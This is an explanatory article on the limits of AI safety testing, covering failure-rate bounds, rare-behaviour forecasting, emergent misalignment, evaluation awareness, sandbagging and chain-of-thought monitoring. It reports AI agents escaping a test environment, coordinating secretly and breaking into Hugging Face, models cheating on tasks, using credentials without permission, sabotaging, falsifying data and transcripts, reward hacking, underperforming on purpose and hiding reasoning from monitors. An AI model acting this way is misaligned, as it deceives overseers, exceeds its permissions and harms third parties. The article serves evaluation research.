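| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
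|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero or 0.3%, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The 0.3% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate. One failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

Whether such a bound is good enough depends on the harm. A library might accept three invented citations per thousand requests if staff check every reference. For a behaviour that could cause a disaster the first time it happens, even one in a million is too high for a service with 10 million daily uses. Establishing even that bound would take about 3 million realistic trials without a failure, and few developers could run and grade that many for every such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*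 (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a large test by current standards. Astra received some flags for serious misbehaviour, about half as many as its predecessor, but even if it had received none, the rule of three would have bounded the rate only at about one in 18,000 tasks. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

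### Where the assumptions break down

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them from the same range of inputs as real use, and that the grader notices every failure. Each assumption can fail, and the true bound is then higher than 3/*n*.

Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If the librarian's 1,000 requests came from 50 templates with 20 variations each, and the model responded the same way to every variation of a template, she would have only 50 independent trials. Her bound would be 3/50, or 6%, twenty times higher. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound, because a clean result then limits only the failures the grader can detect.

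Differences between test inputs and real use are harder to correct for. Suppose a model never invents citations in short chats but does so in 5% of long research tasks. A test of 1,000 short chats would find no invented citations and give an upper bound of 0.3%. If one use in five is a long research task and the rest are short chats, the real rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Testing more short chats would lower the bound but not the real rate. Inputs also change after deployment. Customers connect the model to new tools, and people who want to misuse it keep changing their prompts until one works, so their attempts are neither independent nor typical.

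Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a "deployment simulation" for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a test with 1,000 conversations would find no harassment violations more than 90% of the time.

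To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had written. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work it had not done. For some kinds of misaligned behaviour, the error was too large to be due to chance. This is good accuracy for such rare events, but the check used an old model and old conversations. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its previous system card against later events because it had since changed the method. The simulation also replaces only the last reply, so it can't show how a conversation would have gone if Sol had taken part from the start.

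### Forecasting rare behaviours

When a model passes every prompt in a test, the result does not distinguish prompts it was very unlikely to fail from those it passed by luck. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference between prompts to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt or, with less compute, by calculating the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer.

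Most prompts have elicitation probabilities close to zero, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest. The more prompts people send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extrapolate it to larger numbers of prompts.

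Here is an example with invented figures. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the riskiest prompt has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. The values of −ln *Q* are 4.61 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in prompts divides −ln *Q* by 1.5. (The real method fits a line through all ten points.) Two more divisions give the forecast:

| Number of prompts *n* | −ln *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) | Source of the figure |
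|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once might well have seen no failure. According to the forecast, though, 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a failure about one time in eight.

Small probabilities also add up across prompts. If prompt *i* has the elicitation probability *p*ᵢ and people send each prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is

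1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

With 100,000 prompts that each fail one time in 50,000, this comes to 86%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on several Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. A forecast of 1% would count as a success if the true figure were between 0.1% and 10%. Across all the test sizes they tried, including some with 100 prompts, the share was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding on a release. The method made this mistake about a third of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts made it 72%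 of the time.

This improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper limit on a rate. But the forecasts went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the prompts in the test and in the simulated deployment came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, so the same instructions in other words would not have counted. The method also can't forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of, because a developer has to name a behaviour before measuring its elicitation probability.

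### Why capability tests give lower bounds

A model that solves a problem without cheating is able to solve it, but one that fails may only have needed better elicitation, which covers the prompt, the tools, the thinking time and any extra training. The model's capability is the highest score it could reach with any elicitation method, while testers can report only the highest score among the methods they tried. Apart from luck and scoring errors, the reported score is therefore a lower bound on capability.

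OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 says this, and mentions that others might get better results from the model through further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds (software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). In an August update, however, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort gives the best result among the effort settings OpenAI tried, but someone with a better scaffold could still exceed that result, so the card's July wording was more accurate.

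Sol's own score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, rose with better elicitation. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 88.8 when working as a single model and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to subagents. The share of tasks it failed fell by more than a quarter, from 11.2% to 8.1%.

Refusals can hide even more of what a model knows. OpenAI tests its models on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and compares the scores with an expert baseline of 80%. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 83.8% when it counted them as right. The model's knowledge must lie somewhere in between, but how OpenAI counts refusals determines whether the model appears to score below or above the experts.

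Some gains after release are hard for any developer to anticipate. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* how users can improve a released model's results without retraining it from scratch. Users can pay for more computation per answer. *Position* cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Users can also build better scaffolds, and good ones spread freely once published. Governments and companies can add data or equipment that no tester had, such as classified information about software flaws. Goemans and colleagues therefore consider a model's absolute ceiling increasingly hard to determine. They note that developers have begun to ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, which a test can come closer to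 answering.

A capability score can also be too high, because the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in different ways:

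| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably underestimates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of these tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Counting those attempts as successes measures how well it exploits flaws in a test.

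Testing a model's propensities gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on them. The model may behave better or worse in a test than in use, and recognising the test may itself change its behaviour.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Testers can't try every situation, so they have to assume that a model will behave in untested situations much as it did in tested ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On a set of questions chosen to test for such answers, it gave them about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

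When Betley and colleagues changed the fine-tuning examples so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the original examples had taught the model something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user, and not just a way of writing code.

They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. This model was misaligned in other conversations too, but only with the trigger. Someone who didn't know the trigger could have run a million trials without seeing any misalignment. The rule of three would then have given a correct upper bound on the rate of misalignment, but only for prompts without the trigger.

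Later studies found the same effect with other data and other models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as 500 million parameters on bad medical advice. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly influenced the effect, and they reversed the effect by training on a few hundred harmless examples. So the problem may be easy to fix once someone notices it.

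All these researchers deliberately trained on harmful data, which a developer would try to avoid. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the tasks Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers added standard safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

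### The Hugging Face incident as a check on prediction

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Sol was among the models involved, and OpenAI had just published Sol's test results, so readers can compare the tests with what happened.

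The comparison applies only to Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to another model of similar size, which the company used for internal research and did not intend to release. Sol's system card contained no predictions about that model. A card for a released model does not cover what the developer's unreleased models might do, even though these can also cause harm outside the company.

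OpenAI reported in the July 9 card, and earlier in a June preview, that Sol could find weaknesses in software but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. It also reported that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for. In one case, Sol found login credentials and used them on another machine without permission. OpenAI's monitor grades such behaviour from 0 to 4. Sol had reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, but never level 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan.

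METR had looked mainly at capability. It considered Sol's open cheating a "reassuring sign" because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and so would probably detect worse tendencies too.

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers carried out with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. They divided up the work and, in some cases, risked failing their own task to get information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

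The tests had identified several of the elements involved. Sol's agents reproduced part of the attack and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face to a public page. Copying the data closely resembles one of the card's examples of level 3 behaviour, uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. The reports don't show that Sol could have carried out the whole attack by itself, so they don't refute the card's claim about its hacking ability. But none of the published results had indicated that hundreds of agents would cooperate. METR found that together they achieved things they could not have achieved alone.

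A larger test of single agents would not have revealed this, because the agents affected each other's behaviour. One agent set up the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others had found it and begun to use it. An agent tested by itself would have had no messages to find and nobody to join. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that communicated were at most 6% of them, but that percentage describes this particular run with all its agents, not a fixed tendency of each one. If each agent did have a fixed 6% chance of communicating, a hundred independent trials would almost certainly include a case.

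The behaviour was also spread unevenly over the tasks, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and at least some of these seem to have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. A test with only solvable tasks would probably have shown far less of the behaviour, but customers also give agents impossible tasks by accident, for instance when a file is missing.

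OpenAI attributes the secret communication partly to unexpected generalisation. It had trained models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to exchange information. As with emergent misalignment, training for one situation affected behaviour in another. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI formed it after the event, presents it as a belief, and does not report an experiment that isolates the cause.

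Investigators found the agents' behaviour hard to explain even with the records. OpenAI says a primary cause of the incident was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. But METR concluded that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and used AI systems to do much of the reading, though it describes those systems as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts. Testers who look for rare behaviours in ordinary use have far more text to read and know less about what to look for.

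The incident is also weaker evidence about the products that customers use than it appears from the numbers, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of its released products. Such a large drop would also make the behaviour harder to find. If 5% of agents did this in the research setup and 0.05% in the product, a test of 1,000 independent runs in the product would find no cases about 60% of the time.

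Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI accidentally cleared the board while repairing the affected system. When it restarted the tests, the agents built a new board.

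## What are test results worth when a model can tell it is being tested?

A behavioural test predicts how a model will act in use only if the model acts the same way when tested. A smile detector gives the same result for a photograph whether a tester or a customer submits it. But a language model's input may contain signs that nobody will use the answer, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test from such signs.

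Suppose the librarian tests a model with requests she has made up, and the model recognises a share *a* of them as tests. If it invents citations at the rate *r*₁ when it suspects a test and *r*₂ when it doesn't, she will measure

*a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂.

If a model recognises 90% of a tester's requests as tests and is always careful with those, but invents a citation in 2% of the others, she will measure a rate of 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%. Her readers, whose requests the model takes to be genuine, will get invented citations 2% of the time, ten times the rate she measured. A larger test of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around 0.2% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

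### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked to. It might not make that distinction during ordinary work, though. For example, a model that could pick out the librarian's made-up requests from a mixed pile might not check for them while looking up a reference. A model may also write, unprompted, that it might be in a test, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. Or it may represent that possibility in its activations without writing about it. Any of these makes a test misleading only if the model also behaves differently as a result.

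The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic published the findings in full in the model's system card. The institute mainly tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research as a research agent inside an AI company. It also showed the model pairs of real deployment data and synthetic reproductions, and asked it to identify which was real. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. The task is easier in pairs than in practice, where a model sees only one situation and has nothing to compare it with.

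Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of the runs in which it started the research task afresh, and in 2.8% of those that began partway through a transcript with sabotage already under way. The institute attributes these low figures mainly to new methods for making its simulations realistic. But Opus 5 was the best of the models the institute compared at recognising the simulations, so it may sometimes have noticed one without mentioning it.

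In the test, Opus 5 never began any sabotage, and it actively continued sabotage already under way in only 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. Even so, the institute writes that it "cannot be confident" that these results represent behaviour in deployment. It says it is unclear whether models can act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it, though there is some evidence that they can to some extent. The test also covered only a few scenarios, all about sabotaging research.

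OpenAI reports similar figures for GPT-6 Astra. Three of the six below come from coding work inside the company, either real or from its simulation of more than 54,000 past tasks, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn and another model simulated the responses of the tools. The other three come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage:

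| Model | Setting | Runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Real coding work at OpenAI | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

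Models sometimes suspect a test during real work too, so mentioning one doesn't always mean that the model has found a flaw in the simulation. Because the real work came from a mixture of models, OpenAI relies more on another check. It gave Sol the real and the simulated version of a task and asked it to identify the real one. Sol wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to Sol, but not that it looked realistic to Astra, which mentioned a possible test more than three times as often as Sol did on the same tasks.

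OpenAI also checked whether these mentions could explain Astra's better behaviour. Overall, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. So the mentions don't explain Astra's better behaviour, but the comparison still includes any tasks where Astra suspected a test without saying so.

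Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra often mentioned being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation,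 these figures would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. However, the institute points to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went beyond their task. The institute is running further experiments on how much believing the environment is simulated influences Astra.

### Awareness that a model does not write down

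Counting a model's spontaneous mentions of being tested misses any suspicion it does not state, and Anthropic considers such a count an underestimate. It therefore measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 in other ways. It used probes for directions in the model's activations associated with being tested or monitored. It also used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text, and a grader searched those descriptions for references to a test. At the end of each transcript, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the situation had been a test. This may overestimate awareness, because the question itself may give the model the idea.

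Awareness was high by all three methods in Anthropic's automated audits. It was lowest in scenarios that Anthropic built from its employees' real coding sessions. These scenarios scored about the same as real sessions on the probes, but the NLA and the follow-up question showed markedly more awareness than in real sessions. A developer who used only the probes would have concluded that the scenarios were realistic enough. The measures agreed only weakly across transcripts. Anthropic suggests that each measure may capture a different aspect of evaluation awareness, or that the measures are noisy or flawed.

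All the measures were higher for more suspicious scenarios, which suggests that they detect something real. Claude Mythos Preview had rated each scenario's suspiciousness from 1 to 10. A request to explain research on money and happiness scored 1, while scenarios such as an attempt to have a purchasing assistant buy weapons-grade nuclear material scored 9 or 10. Realistic detail can't make a request for weapons-grade material seem ordinary, but the test may still be representative if the same request in real life would also make the model suspect a test. Anthropic can't check this because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

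Even when a model says it suspects a test, that doesn't show what it would have done without the suspicion. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose, queued for automatic dispensing with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this a "classic agentic safety test", worked out what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be, and decided to raise the alarm without interfering. That might be a sensible response in a real pharmacy too, but the transcript can't show whether Mythos 5 would have done the same there.

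OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. It has another model look for such cases in the chain of thought, but acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour. To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep everything else the same.

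### Suppressing the representation of a test

Researchers can attempt this by changing the model's activations. They give the model two nearly identical prompts, one stating that an AI is undergoing a test and the other that it is having a conversation. The difference between the activations gives a direction *v* associated with tests. While the model works on a scenario, the researchers subtract some of this direction from each activation *a*:

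*a*′ = *a* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. For example, if the activation is (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the conversation prompt, then *v* is (2, 0). Subtracting half of *v* from (3, 1) gives (2, 1), halfway between the two. The researchers then run the same scenarios with and without the change. If the model behaves worse with it, the representation of a test was probably helping to keep its behaviour good.

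For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried four such directions. Because any change to the activations might affect behaviour, it also subtracted control directions derived from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It kept the changes to roughly a tenth of the size of a typical activation, since stronger ones began to produce unusual or broken text.

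When Anthropic subtracted one direction, which contrasted testing with conversation, the model mentioned tests less in the automated audits and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful instructions or with people trying to misuse it. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above Opus 4.5's normal rate but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic subtracted.

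Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in deployment than its test results suggest. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and would do the same with a real request. In that case, suppressing the suspicion of being tested removes a safeguard that the deployed model would still have. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the higher rate isn't an estimate of how Opus 4.6 behaves in deployment.

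The unchanged result in the blackmail test is also hard to interpret, because suppression was incomplete. Anthropic took activations from 50 tokens in each transcript and used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, to look for signs that the model recognised a test. Suppression almost eliminated written mentions, but unwritten signs became less frequent and were still fairly common. Awareness may have little effect on whether Opus 4.6 resorts to blackmail, or enough awareness may have remained to prevent it.

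Anthropic reports that interfering with evaluation-related reasoning in the later Mythos 5 generally had only a limited effect on its behaviour. But Anthropic had also found that its measures of the model's awareness of being tested disagreed, so interfering with only a few directions may well have missed part of that awareness.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on grader awareness in Mythos 5, which is when the model represents its work as something a grader will score. Anthropic had found that this became more common while training an earlier version of the model, especially in coding tasks where the model could exploit the grader. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness on such tasks, the model drew less attention to its own good conduct, flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, and less often declared that it was following instructions. Its behaviour scores also fell. The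 model seems to have learned to present its work to please a grader. Anthropic saw no serious misalignment appear, and grader awareness was low in Anthropic's real internal use of the model.

Grader awareness was not the only cause. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. A model may therefore behave differently in a test because of the wording, the tools or the kind of task, even if it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Suppressing awareness would not correct for these differences, so developers also need tests that resemble real use in these respects.

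### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of a dangerous capability could also deliberately do badly on it, which is called sandbagging. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging.

They also compared snapshots from different points in training, since a drop in scores might reveal sandbagging that the model did not mention. Scores fell markedly on eight of about 200 tasks. Anthropic could point to a harmless reason for most of these drops, such as more frequent refusals, but could only partly explain two in tests related to weapons. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, or its tendency to refuse, did not significantly change its scores on two sets of biology questions. This is evidence against sandbagging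 on those questions, but they were not among the tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires.

Anthropic had a model grade 850 transcripts from Opus 5 and looked more closely at eighteen of them. In sixteen, Opus 5 had found a way to get extra points but decided that using it would be cheating or would miss the point of the task. Declining to cheat lowers the score without hiding any genuine ability. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

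These reviews depend largely on what the model writes. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model did not mention it. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to sandbag and hide it, and concluded that OpenAI would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging reliably. Neither company reports that its released model does this unprompted, but because they cannot rule it out, a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

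### What the chain of thought can reveal

Developers rely on the chain of thought for many of these checks, and there are good reasons to expect it to be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that on sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to put some of its reasoning in the chain of thought. While the model processes one token, information can only move up through its layers, so to continue a long sequence of steps it has to write intermediate results as text and read them again. On easier tasks, the model could work without writing anything down, but it may still tend to write out its reasoning.

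A model's written reasoning can help a monitor, a program that reads the text and flags suspicious cases. Developers usually train reasoning models on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

They also explain why the chain of thought is only partial evidence. A model can write harmless-looking reasoning and leave out the part that would give it away. Some dangerous actions may need so little reasoning that none of it has to appear in the text. Nothing guarantees that the text will remain readable either. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways it could become less useful:

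- With much more training on correct answers alone, a model may drift away from ordinary language.
- If developers also reward how the reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.
- Training on the final answer can change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.
- New designs may let models carry out long reasoning in their activations, without writing it down.

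*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track two properties of a model's chain of thought, using an ordinary language model as the judge. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A legible chain of thought can still leave out the decisive step.

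Anthropic ran a more demanding check on Opus 4.6 to find out whether its readable reasoning contained a hidden code. It trained two copies of the base model on 11,000 solutions to maths problems, one with the original reasoning and the other with paraphrases, which would have removed most information hidden in word choice or punctuation. Both copies did about equally well on a maths competition, so a hidden code probably contributed little to the results. But the check covered only maths and could not detect reasoning that the model never wrote down.

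There are already signs of some of the problems that Korbak and colleagues describe. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser, harder to interpret and contained more jargon than that of earlier models. In the audits of Opus 5, a grader flagged more of the model's reasoning as illegible than it had for Opus 4.8, but less of it as unfaithful. A developer can also train on the reasoning by accident. For Opus 4.6, a technical error led Anthropic to include the reasoning in the reward on fewer than 0.01% of training runs.

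*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers also need to measure what a model can do without a chain of thought. If a model could cause a catastrophe without writing any reasoning, reading its reasoning would not be enough to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute tested this ability with competition maths problems. It estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Sol solves half of the problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, while Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and maths problems are not dangerous tasks. Even so, the results suggest that Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning than Sol does.

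### Better test results from a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so, and it sometimes succeeded. In one test, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and the reasoning became less revealing. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every case in that test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject.

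Astra's reasoning was also less informative in tests where nobody encouraged it to hide anything. In these tests, a monitor has to work out, for example, whether a hint influenced the model's answer. Most of the decline came from Astra writing much shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. When it wrote more, the gap with Sol mostly closed, although a difference remained in a few tests. A monitor that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to flaws in the tests.

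The favourable reading is that Astra has become more capable and better behaved, and writes less because it has less need to. Tests that judge actions support this reading. In one, a model working on an office task ran into a restriction such as a denied login. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained Astra on it. In simulated workplaces, harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra when neither model had instructions about asking for confirmation.

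Some of the apparent improvement may be a failure to detect misbehaviour. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, it will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. Poorer detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught serious misbehaviour by Astra at about 47% of the rate it did for Sol. OpenAI's results neither show nor rule out a drop that large on these tasks.

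The unfavourable reading does not easily explain the workplace results, which depend on what Astra did rather than what it wrote. However, these results come from artificial scenarios that Astra may have recognised as tests. The coding simulation is closer to real use, but it relies on reasoning that has become less informative. Since the two kinds of test have different weaknesses and both found an improvement, Astra probably behaves better than Sol on tasks like these. Neither test gives a reliable estimate of how often Astra still misbehaves in real use. That would require evidence from real deployments, checked by people or tools that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

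*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor over time. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, told Mills that the lack of insight into Astra's reasoning was "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". Mills also mentions a report in *The Information* that a new technique may have made Astra's thoughts less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says that Astra doesn't reason in a hidden layer and that it did not intend the model to write less. It is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models, and is exploring monitors that read activations instead.

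## What do current system cards say about what their authors do not know?

OpenAI and Anthropic both write in their system cards about gaps in what they know about their models. OpenAI can't say how often Astra still misbehaves in real use, and Anthropic can't say how its models would act if they never suspected they were being tested. A librarian choosing a model based partly on these documents would want to know which results a gap affects, whether the developer tested the model her readers will get, and whether the developer's overall verdict reflects its own doubts.

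Three sets of results from the second half of 2026 compare as follows:

| | Claude Opus 5 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Final version with safeguards, unless Anthropic specifies another | Many safety tests on the model without the product's safeguards | One underlying model for both products |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute and others | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute and others | UK AI Security Institute, METR and the evaluator Frontier Design |
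| A limit the developer states | A sufficiently clever model could fool the assessment | An absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings | The models often suspect a test, so their behaviour is harder to predict |
| Verdict on alignment | Risk "very low" | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor | Risk "low" |

### Which version the developer tested

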